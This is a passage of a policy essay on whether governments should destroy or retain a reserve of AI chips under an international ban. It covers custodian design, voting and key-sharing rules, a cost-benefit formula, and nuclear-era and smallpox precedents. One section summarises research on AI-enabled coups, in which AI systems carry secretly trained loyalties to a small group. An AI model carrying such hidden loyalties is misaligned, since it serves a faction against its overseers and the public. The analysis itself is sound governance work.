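The IOCCR's leaders could use advanced AI only for a few purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences against it. They would serve fixed terms, and national authorities would watch their work continuously. A large enough minority of member states (about 30 per cent, in the proposal's illustration) could impose a pause or switch off the chips. Any state with suitable weapons could also bomb the sites as a last resort, so the IOCCR would put them far from cities.

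The IOCCR would be modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries set up in the early 1950s. The Community's executive, the High Authority, could act quickly, but national ministers had to approve some decisions, and an assembly could dismiss it. These checks worked in 1959, when unsold coal piled up and the ministers refused the High Authority's request for crisis powers to limit production. But companies still owned the mines, and the High Authority had no means of overpowering a government, whereas the IOCCR would control the most capable AI in the world.

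The effect of the 30 per cent rule also depends on how the members count votes. If all 193 members of the United Nations joined and each had one vote, any 58 of them could switch off everyone's chips. Some would lose little by doing so, and could demand money or trade concessions in return for leaving the chips on. If votes were proportional to population, China and India could switch off the chips together. If votes were proportional to present computing capacity, the United States could do so alone, and the other members could not do so without it. Whichever method the negotiators chose, at least one major power would have a strong reason to reject it.

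According to the proposal, members would have no rational incentive to defect, because they would gain so much by staying and would expect to get caught. This seems too confident. A government that thought it could disable the off-switches on its own soil might expect to gain more by defecting than the IOCCR could offer.

Letting a minority stop the chips would work better under a ban. Each shutdown in MSADS would interrupt research that members wanted, whereas a shutdown under a ban would interrupt only existing AI services or an emergency response. Members could therefore more easily accept a low threshold for stopping the chips. The IOCCR would also need far fewer chips and would have no new AI of its own, though it would have less to offer countries that were unsure about joining.

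### How a custodian could misuse the chips

A custodian's leaders or staff could misuse the chips secretly while the inspectors still thought they were guarding a reserve, whereas a government that seized chips on its soil would at least do so openly.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could help a small group take over a country. Coup leaders have usually needed many soldiers and officials to obey them. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards. AI systems that did the work of soldiers and officials might not refuse. The paper's main concerns are AI that is loyal to a single leader, loyalties secretly trained into a system, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable systems.

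Destroying everyone else's chips would give the custodian nearly exclusive access to AI computing power. At the earlier cautious rate of two copies of an existing model per chip, 600,000 chips could run 1.2 million copies around the clock. These copies could search for software flaws, write propaganda or plan a takeover, and a limit on training would not prevent this because the custodian would not need a new model. Davidson and co-authors recommend checking models for secret loyalties and sharing access to powerful capabilities among several groups. A custodian could follow this advice by running only models that outsiders had examined and letting several members see what it used them for.

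Ordinary users would also have to trust whoever ran the chips. A critic reviewing the AI Futures Project's Plan A objects that governments could read nearly everything people ask AI systems to do. By the critic's account, the plan would set aside only 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer services guaranteed to keep no record of conversations, while up to 100 billion could run without that guarantee. A Plan A author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that other plans for building advanced AI would make surveillance worse. Sealed chips avoid this danger because nobody uses them, which favours sealing any chips that people do not need every day.

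A joint US-China council could work as intended and still leave two governments in control of every other country's access to AI. They might promise to admit more members later, but people rarely give up a veto. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have kept theirs since 1945, although the council has added seats without vetoes. The same critic doubts that Washington or Beijing would let third countries break a tie between them. In the discussion under the review, another participant argues that for any plan to share power, there is a very similar plan that leaves the power with whoever carries it out, and that these people would rationally choose the second plan. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since governments have sometimes accepted limits on themselves, but it is a good reason to agree on the safeguards before anyone hands over chips.

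Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents kept renewing it for more than 45 years. The expiry date has had little effect because the president, who benefits from the powers, can also extend them.

### The 1946 dispute over atomic weapons

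The United States faced a similar choice when it was the only country with atomic bombs. In March 1946 a group of advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium and the plants that could turn it into bomb material (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Historians usually call their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after two officials who oversaw the work.

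The advisers wanted to spread the authority's plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have similar ones on theirs. They did not expect the authority to defend its plants against the host country, and thought its guards could be little more than a token force. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed choosing host countries on strategic grounds and letting each host pick a site that suited its need for electricity.

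They also wanted to keep the stockpiles small and, where possible, in a form that was hard to use in bombs. A government that seized them would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war, and the seizure would be a clear warning. A United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the authority roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies.

The transition to international control was the hard part. The plants and bombs would stay in the United States at first, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that if the plan broke down at any point during the transition, their country would be "in a favorable position." A Soviet reader could take this as a reason to reject the plan.

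Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the new controls were working. Baruch added that states must be punished for violations and must not be able to veto the punishment. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the agreement taking effect. They would work out the controls separately, and the Security Council veto would stay.

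Each side's conduct gave the other grounds for suspicion. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. The Soviet Union started its first nuclear reactor on 25 December. On 30 December the UN commission approved a version of Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

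In talks about chips, the American government might likewise offer to destroy its stock once inspectors had found China's hidden chips, while China might ask it to destroy the stock first. There would be more room to compromise than in 1946, because both sides have chips and can give them up in matched stages. Balanced siting could also ease the dispute over who acts first, because the United States could move part of its stock abroad early on. This would reassure China more than a promise would, and the United States would give up less than if it destroyed the chips.

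But the advisers' figure of a year or more does not apply to chips, because it depended on how long it took to turn seized material into weapons. With chips, the delay depends on how many the seizing government gets and how good its algorithms are.

The American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn went further in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958). They proposed that all countries disarm and that the United Nations keep an armed force, recruited mainly from smaller countries. This force would not normally have nuclear weapons. A separate UN authority would hold some, and could give them to the force only if the General Assembly declared that a country had used nuclear weapons or was about to.

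Clark and Sohn's plan assigned different people to guard the weapons, to use them and to order their use. A chip agreement could similarly keep model weights from the guards and building keys from the AI engineers. Their condition for releasing the weapons would be harder to copy, because a covert AI project is much harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion.

The plan, which no state has come close to adopting, shows how much a government would have to give up before an international body could safely hold the only stock of something so powerful. The body could not defend its chips from countries that kept their armies unless it had a strong enough army of its own, and countries would then have to worry about the body itself.

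### Dispersal, caps and public accounts

The parties could divide a reserve among host countries so that no government would gain much by seizing its share. The table assumes that ten countries each hold 60,000 H100-equivalents.

| Who seizes the chips on its soil | Chips seized | Time for 10^28 FLOP | Chips left to the others | Time the others need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One host | 60,000 | 5.3 years | 540,000 | 7 months |
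| Three hosts acting together | 180,000 | 21 months | 420,000 | 9 months |
| Six hosts acting together | 360,000 | 11 months | 240,000 | 16 months |
| A single host with the whole reserve | 600,000 | 6 months | None | Not possible |

Dispersing the chips among several countries would work well against a single host that seized those on its territory, because it would need more than five years while the others could overtake it in months. However, the others would need time to bring their chips together or link them, and a country with hidden chips could add them to the ones it seized. Dispersal would fail if most of the hosts belonged to one alliance, so negotiators should count chips by alliance as well as by country.

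Each of these sites would still pose a risk, because 60,000 chips could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in under five hours. A site could hold only about 30 chips if it had to stay below that limit for a whole year. Dispersing the chips can therefore prevent a quick run to superintelligence, but it isn't enough to enforce the draft's much lower limit.

A cap on the total stock of chips is simpler and protects against more kinds of abuse. It limits what a host, an alliance or the custodian's staff could do, even if every lock and voting rule failed. The parties should require a unanimous vote only to raise the cap. If lowering it also required one, any member could block the reductions that better algorithms would make necessary.

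The custodian could also store the parts separately, with the processors in one country and the fast network cables and switches in another. A host country that seized the processors would then have to buy or build the missing equipment. The 1946 advisers similarly wanted to keep uranium in a form that was hard to use in bombs, but separating chip parts would give much less protection, because companies make network equipment for many other purposes.

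Public records would help countries without a vote. The custodian could publish how many chips each site held, how much electricity it used, who had entered, and how each member had voted. A site with 60,000 H100s would draw nearly 80 megawatts with all of them running, so outside researchers could check the published figures against satellite images of its heat. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would receive all the technical body's information, while the public would get the details only if the Director-General thought releasing them might reduce the chance of extinction. That condition seems too narrow. Publishing a site's location might help thieves, but any government able to attack the site would probably already know where it was.

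Orders to use the reserve should expire automatically. A 30-day order covering all 600,000 chips would allow about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, so a custodian would need seven such orders to reach 10^28. Each renewal would give the other members a chance to object. But the custodian would keep any model it had trained so far, and it could ignore an order's expiry unless the chips also required fresh codes from other members to run. The body that renews an order should be different from the one that issued it, as with emergency changes under the MIRI draft.

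### Fast release or many vetoes

Rivals can share control of a chip reserve if each holds one of the keys needed to use it. Britain and the United States shared control of 60 Thor nuclear missiles in England this way between 1959 and 1963. A British officer's key launched the missile and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither government could fire an armed missile alone. Chips could be secured with physical locks, secret codes or both.

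More keys make misuse harder but also make it more likely that someone will block a justified release. As an invented example, suppose each keyholder independently agrees to a justified release 90 per cent of the time and to an abusive one 20 per cent of the time. The last column shows what happens if one keyholder is the cheat and always refuses.

| Keys needed | Chance of a justified release | Chance of an abusive release | Justified release if a keyholder is the cheat |
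|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 90% | 20% | 0% |
| Both of two | 81% | 4% | 0% |
| Three of five | 99% | 6% | 95% |
| All five | 59% | 0.03% | 0% |

On a council of the United States and China, either country could block the use of a joint reserve against itself. These are also the countries most able to run a large covert project, so the council would be useless in the case that matters most. Baruch tried to solve this problem in 1946 by denying violators a veto. On a council of two, that would leave the accuser to decide alone, so either government could unlock the reserve just by accusing the other.

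Requiring three keys out of five would avoid both problems if the keyholders judged independently, but they might not. If three of the five were close allies and always agreed, they would act as a single custodian, and the chance of an abusive release would go back up to 20 per cent. Washington and Beijing would each have to accept the other three keyholders, which might leave only the few countries that depend on neither for trade or protection.

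Speed is a smaller problem, at least for releasing the chips. Under the MIRI draft, a member accused of a violation has five days to explain itself, and a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council calling a surprise inspection. The keyholders could therefore have their first evidence in about a week. If the defector still needed six months, a week's wait would take only about 4 per cent of that time. The keyholders would have less time to debate if the defector were a month from finishing, but the reserve would probably be too small to catch up by then anyway.

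Stopping the chips has to be faster than starting them. If a custodian began to misuse them, or a host seized them, the other members should not have to wait for a vote. The parties could require three keys to start the reserve and allow any two members to stop it. A member that was cheating could then halt a justified response with the help of one ally, so the parties might exclude the accused member and require two of the others to agree. A slow or clumsy voting system could be tolerable with a small reserve but would be disastrous with a large one.

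If the United States and China would not let anyone else hold a key, they could each keep a small stock. With 160,000 H100-equivalents, either would need about two years to reach 10^28 FLOP, and neither would need the other's permission to respond to cheating. Other countries would have no say, but the two governments would have less power over them than if they kept today's stocks. A joint reserve, with a veto for each government, would be harder to justify. They could use it only against weaker countries, which they could usually stop by other means, and each would always have to worry that the other might seize it.

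## Deciding how much to destroy, how much to keep and when

Chips are worth keeping only if they would reduce more danger than they would create. Written as a rule, a government should keep them if

(chance of a covert project × harm the reserve would avert) + (chance of lawful reversal × value of a quicker restart) > (chance of collapse × extra harm the stock would do) + (chance of custodial abuse × its harm)

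All the chances should cover the same period, which is ten years in the examples below. The harms and benefits also need a common unit, such as percentage-point changes in the chance that AI turns out well.

| Term | What to estimate |
|---|---|
| Chance of a covert project | The chance that a hidden project gets close enough to a banned system to be dangerous |
| Harm the reserve would avert | How much better things would then go because the parties had kept chips |
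| Chance of lawful reversal | The chance that the parties lift the ban by the agreed procedure |
| Value of a quicker restart | What they would gain by not having to rebuild the chips first |
| Chance of collapse | The chance that a major party openly abandons the ban |
| Extra harm the stock would do | How much worse the collapse would go than if the chips were gone, including the loss of warning time |
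| Chance of custodial abuse | The chance that whoever holds the chips misuses them while the ban still stands |
| Harm of custodial abuse | How much that misuse would reduce the chance of a good outcome |

The harm a reserve would avert is easy to overstate. If other governments would probably find a covert project and bomb it, the reserve averts harm only in the cases where bombing would fail and the chips would help. A case in which a government seizes its own chips and leaves the ban counts as collapse, and counting it again as abuse would make keeping the chips look worse than it is.

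The rule also leaves out the everyday value of AI services, which would be most of what people lost if the chips were destroyed. A government can add that value to the left-hand side for chips that stay running, but it should then be clear about how much risk it is accepting to keep the services.

### Working the rule with Plan A's figures

One of Plan A's authors puts the ten-year risk from a covert project at about 20 per cent, and a colleague puts the chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades at about 50 per cent. Leaving out lawful reversal and custodial abuse for the moment, the rule becomes

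20% × harm averted > 50% × extra harm

To be worth keeping, the reserve has to prevent more than 2.5 times as much harm if there is a covert project as the stock would add if the ban collapsed.

That test would be hard to pass. The same author guesses that the world has a 20 per cent chance of a great future with no slowdown at all, and a collapse might return it to about the same chance. At worst, a large stock of chips would take away all 20 points, and the reserve would then have to add 50 points after a covert project. The author thinks a covert project would be about 1.3 times worse than a collapse, which suggests a starting point of about 15 per cent. The reserve would have to raise that to 65 per cent. The author gives only 50 per cent to a crude ten-year slowdown enforced by limits on computing, and it is hard to see how an emergency response could do better. If the stock took away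 only 4 points, however, the reserve would need to add 10, which is easier to believe.

The ratio falls if the parties can destroy the chips as soon as someone breaks the agreement. Suppose this removes 80 per cent of the extra harm. The ratio then drops from 2.5 to 0.5, which means the reserve has to avert only half as much harm as the full stock would have added. But Forethought doubts that governments would go through with it. If they destroyed the chips only half the time, this would remove 40 per cent of the extra harm, and the ratio would be 1.5.

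The team estimated these probabilities for a managed slowdown, so they are only illustrative here. A ban on research would give a covert project less to copy, but no lawful project would stay ahead of it. A ban might collapse sooner than a slowdown because it costs more, or last longer because nobody is adding chips. Anyone using the rule for a real decision would need new estimates.

### Which assumptions reverse the answer

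The next table uses all four parts of the rule. At the start, the reserve averts 20 points of harm, and the stock adds 10 points to the harm from a collapse. A quicker restart is worth 1.3 points after allowing for the chance of lawful reversal, as in the earlier example where both the chips and the factories were gone. The custodian has a 5 per cent chance of abusing the chips, which would do 20 points of harm. These numbers are invented, and they nearly balance so that the effect of each change is easy to see.

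| Assumption | For keeping | Against keeping | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 5.3 | 6.0 | Destroy |
| Destruction on breach removes 80% of the extra harm | 5.3 | 2.0 | Keep |
| The same, but governments go through with it half the time | 5.3 | 4.0 | Keep |
| Chance of collapse is 25%, not 50% | 5.3 | 3.5 | Keep |
| Chance of a covert project is 5%, not 20% | 2.3 | 6.0 | Destroy |
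| The reserve averts 5 points, not 20 | 2.3 | 6.0 | Destroy |
| The stock adds 20 points to a collapse, not 10 | 5.3 | 11.0 | Destroy |
| Destruction on breach removes 80%, but the chance of abuse is 25% | 5.3 | 6.0 | Destroy |

In all of these cases, the decision depends mostly on how likely the ban is to collapse, how much the chips would worsen a collapse, and whether the reserve would help against a covert project. The value of a quick restart matters little. Once the parties have a reliable way to destroy the chips after a breach, the chips' custodian becomes the largest remaining danger.

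The rule assumes that the chance of collapse is the same whether or not the parties keep the chips. If governments would be more tempted to leave the ban when working chips are within reach, the right-hand side is too small. Suppose that keeping the chips raises the chance of collapse by 10 percentage points, and that a collapse is 30 points worse than the ban holding. That adds 3 points to the case against keeping them, enough to reverse the result in the fourth row of the table.

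Pessimists who expect any collapse to end in extinction can also get a misleading answer if they put the extra harm at nearly zero for that reason. The extra harm has to include the years that destroying the chips would have gained.

### Why the answer need not be all or nothing

A government can apply the rule to each batch of chips separately, because the first few thousand do much more good than the last few million. This table shows how long it would take someone who seized every retained chip to perform 10^28 FLOP.

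| Total kept (H100-equivalents) | What the latest batch adds | Time for 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Finding software flaws, helping inspectors | 32 years |
| 20,000 | Safety research on existing models | 16 years |
| 150,000 | A chance of overtaking a small covert project | 2 years |
| 1 million | A chance of overtaking a larger one, or one found late | 4 months |
| 50 million | Today's commercial AI services | 2 days |

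The first 20,000 chips pass the test under almost any assumptions, at least until algorithms improve a great deal. Keeping the last 49 million would add almost nothing against a covert project, so the case for keeping them depends on their commercial value and on the parties' ability to destroy them in time. The hard decision is about the chips in between, which make up less than 2 per cent of the world's stock.

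### Sizing a reserve against a hidden stock

Under the earlier assumptions, about 317,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10^28 FLOP in a year. Dividing 317,000 by the size of a hidden stock, in H100-equivalents, gives the number of years the defector needs to perform that much computation. The parties then subtract the time before their own chips start work, including the time to discover the project, agree on a response and switch the chips on. Dividing 317,000 by the remaining years gives the reserve they need to finish at the same time as the defector.

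| Hidden stock | Time it needs | Reserve needed if it starts after 6 months | Reserve needed if it starts after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 6.3 years | 54,000 | 59,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 years | 119,000 | 146,000 |
| 250,000 | 15 months | 413,000 | 1.2 million |
| 700,000 | 5 months | Too late | Too late |

A six-month delay in finding a secret project nearly triples the reserve needed to catch up if the project has 250,000 hidden chips, Plan A's median estimate, but hardly changes it if the project has 50,000. At the top of Plan A's range, the parties would need to find the project within weeks, because no reserve can catch up with a defector that has already finished.

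If the parties also want the custodian's breakout time to be at least two years, they can keep no more than about 160,000 chips. That reserve could catch up with a hidden stock of about 127,000 chips if it started after six months, or 106,000 if it started after a year. Plan A's median for the hidden stock is well above both, so the parties would have to accept a shorter breakout time for the custodian, rely on sabotage or force, or keep searching until they were fairly sure that no more than about 100,000 chips remained hidden. Searching seems best, because finding hidden chips slows the defector without making the custodian more dangerous.

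The figures assume that both sides have equally good algorithms. If the defector had secretly doubled its efficiency, 100,000 hidden chips would do the work of 200,000, and a reserve that started after a year would need 540,000 chips instead of 146,000. The parties would also need spares to replace chips that failed in storage. To match a rival that was only running today's models, they would need about as many chips as it had.

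### The Soviet offer to keep some missiles

Governments argued over a similar reserve in the 1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union had each drafted a treaty on general and complete disarmament, under which states would give up nearly all their weapons in three stages. In the first stage, the Soviet draft would have required states to destroy every missile, bomber and other vehicle that could deliver a nuclear weapon. The Americans objected that states would still need some protection while they disarmed.

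In September 1962 Andrei Gromyko, by then Soviet foreign minister, proposed an exception at the UN General Assembly. The Soviet Union and the United States could each keep a "strictly limited and agreed number" of intercontinental, anti-missile and anti-aircraft missiles until the end of the second stage, in case somebody broke the treaty by hiding missiles or combat aircraft. A year later Gromyko extended this to the end of the third stage and included nuclear warheads, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1325th Meeting* (1963). Another United Nations record shows that the Western plan would have destroyed 30 per cent of delivery vehicles by the end of the first stage, 65 per cent by the end of the second and the rest by the end of the third.

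American officials discussed the 1962 offer in private the following July. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, July 8, among Meeting of Committee of Principals* records that William Foster, who ran the arms control agency, thought the offer might be a serious concession. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, opposed deep cuts in missiles alone, because the United States would lose its nuclear superiority while the Soviet Union kept its larger conventional forces.

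The officials also disagreed about whether they could check what the Soviet Union had left. John McCone, the director of the CIA, said that American intelligence could not measure the remaining missiles accurately enough. Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, thought that inspecting factories and watching the destruction might be enough for a cut of 30 or even 50 per cent, but he agreed with McCone about very deep cuts. Deep cuts in chips would also require more accurate checks, because 100,000 hidden chips matter little while each side has millions but a great deal once each has only 100,000.

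Foster asked why the United States could rely on intelligence when it built up its forces but not when it reduced them. McNamara replied that it had allowed a 100 per cent safety margin when building them. A similar margin for AI chips would double the reserve needed against 100,000 hidden chips found after a year, from 146,000 to 292,000. It would also cut the custodian's own breakout time from about two years to 13 months, so each side would see the other's margin as a threat.

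The offer then stalled in Geneva. In March 1964 a Bulgarian delegate complained that Western governments wanted to settle inspection before agreeing what to inspect, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Seventy-Third Meeting* (1964). By September, after two years, the delegates were still arguing about the principle of a small missile force, according to the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Fourteenth Meeting* (1964). The Soviet Union and its allies wanted everyone to accept the principle before a working group of experts discussed the details. By a Czechoslovak delegate's account, Western governments were willing to discuss the idea but rejected the principle, saying that it was vague and would upset the military balance.

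The talks might have failed whatever the two sides had decided about the missiles. In *The Soviet Strategic Interest in Limited Disarmament* (1964), the CIA analyst Halpern doubted that any Soviet leader seriously regarded full disarmament as a strategic goal. By 1968 the talks had given way to narrower measures such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Sliwon, *Lessons Learned*, 2015). So the episode does not show that a small reserve is unworkable, but it is a warning against agreeing to a "limited" stock and leaving the number for later. A chip agreement should state the number, or a formula for calculating it from the estimated hidden stock.

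### An order of steps

The parties should start with reversible steps and use the time to learn what they need to know before taking irreversible ones.

1. Count the declared chips and compare the register with manufacturers' sales records. An error of 2 per cent in a stock of 50 million would be a million chips, more than the top of Plan A's range for hidden Chinese chips. A count that accurate would be good enough to start destroying chips but not to finish.
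2. Switch off every chip that has no permitted use and take away the fast network cables. Owners would lose money, but they could have the chips running again within weeks if the agreement failed early.
3. Search for hidden chips. Each side should keep a low and a high estimate of what the other might still have, and update both as inspectors visit more sites.
4. Destroy the declared chips in matched instalments. The first 80 or 90 per cent could go while the search continues, because both sides would still have a substantial stock. Further instalments should depend on the high estimate, which might have to fall to 250,000 before the parties went below 10 per cent of the original stock and to 100,000 before they went below 1 per cent.
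5. Review the remainder every year, applying the rule again and lowering the cap as algorithms improve. By then the parties should know more about questions that Forethought expects only experience to answer, such as whether they can eliminate covert projects and destroy chips quickly after a breach.

The thresholds in the fourth step are illustrative. China might want to pause earlier than the United States, since 10 per cent of its declared stock is only 500,000 chips.

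The parties could not undo the mistake of destroying everything first. Suppose they shredded every declared chip and then found a covert project with 250,000 chips. Factories that were still running could replace a small reserve within weeks. If the parties had dismantled the factories too, replacing it might take ten years, while the defector needed 15 months. The parties should therefore stop production early but keep the factories' buildings and machines intact and under guard until the search is well advanced.

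The starting numbers in the earlier table show how much a search could be worth. With a 20 per cent chance of a dangerous covert project, destroying the chips at once was 0.7 points better than keeping them. A search might show, with equal odds, that the true chance was either 5 per cent or 35 per cent. If it was 5 per cent, the parties should destroy the chips, which would be 3.7 points better than keeping them. If it was 35 per cent, they should keep them. Searching before deciding would therefore be better than simply keeping the chips by 1.85 points on average, or by about 1.5 if the search took two years and the parties lost a fifth of the ten-year benefit by waiting.

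That calculation assumes the parties will destroy the chips if the result favours it. If the chance that they would never do so after a two-year search were greater than about even, they would do better to destroy the chips at once. They might keep putting it off because owners would lobby for another year, officials would find new uses for the chips, and no search could prove that nothing was hidden.

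### The smallpox virus

The smallpox virus shows how long a temporary reserve can last. In 1975, 75 laboratories had samples, but by 1984 only two still did, one in Moscow and one in Atlanta, according to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*. The disease was gone by 1980. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, where the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) meet, set June 1999 as the date for destroying the last stocks. The United States and Russia still have them, which WHO's *Smallpox* calls "temporary retention".

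The Assembly has revisited the question many times. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), it asked for a major review of the research in 2007 and reaffirmed its earlier decisions in 2011, after the review was complete. In May 2024 member states held that research on the virus should continue, according to WHO. That November WHO's advisory committee recommended more work on drugs, vaccines and tests, with as little live virus as possible used to develop the tests.

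Supporters of keeping the virus can cite real benefits. Regulators have approved several drugs against smallpox, including tecovirimat and the Russian NIOCH-14, and doctors have used smallpox vaccines and drugs against mpox, a related disease that spread to 128 countries between 2022 and 2024. Early data have shown resistance to tecovirimat in a few patients who needed long treatment, which is a reason to develop other drugs. WHO reported to its executive board that the committee considers access to live virus essential for this work and does not expect the work to finish soon. The virus might also return through terrorism or from a forgotten sample. In 2014 workers found old smallpox vials in a storeroom near Washington, and tests showed that two still contained live virus.

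The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, wants the smallpox stocks destroyed. PHM's *Smallpox eradication* argues that the two laboratories are not free from risk, and notes that by 2019 the advisory committee saw no need for live virus in vaccine work beyond the studies it had already approved. The committee was divided about whether diagnostic tests needed live virus, and still wanted it for developing drugs. PHM also claims that destroying the virus in 1996 would have prevented anyone from making it artificially, because nobody had yet sequenced it, but scientists had published a complete sequence by 1994. PHM does have a point about delay. Making such a virus from its sequence has become much easier since then, and in 2018 Canadian researchers reported building the related horsepox virus from DNA ordered by post, so destroying the samples now would give less protection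 than it would have in 1999. Delay is a problem with chips too, because better algorithms could make a small hidden stock dangerous while governments were still discussing the declared one.

So far the delay has not led to a disaster, and the inspections seem to work. When WHO (2026) inspected the Atlanta laboratory in April and May, it found nothing that needed immediate correction. Keeping the virus may have been the right decision. But the reasons for keeping it have changed over the years, and the two governments that hold it are the ones that have argued for more time, as Dawn reported from one of the debates. A government with a reserve of AI chips would have much more to gain from delay, because the chips would be useful every day.

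Efforts to destroy the remaining samples of rinderpest, a cattle disease that vets had eradicated by 2011, have gone somewhat better. International agencies have been gathering the samples, recording their genetic sequences and then destroying the samples. Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2022) counted 14 institutions that still had some in *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication*. Keeping the sequence makes it easier to give up the sample. The equivalent for chips would be to keep the designs under guard, which would make rebuilding easier for everyone, including a defector who stole them.

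Setting a date did not get the smallpox stocks destroyed, because the World Health Assembly could vote to postpone it. A chip agreement could make postponement harder by requiring both the United States and China to approve each extension of the reserve. If either refused, the chips would be destroyed. But a government with a large hidden stock would want to refuse. The agreement should therefore let the other country inspect any site where it suspects hidden chips before the last chips are destroyed, and pause the destruction if the refusing country does not let inspectors in.
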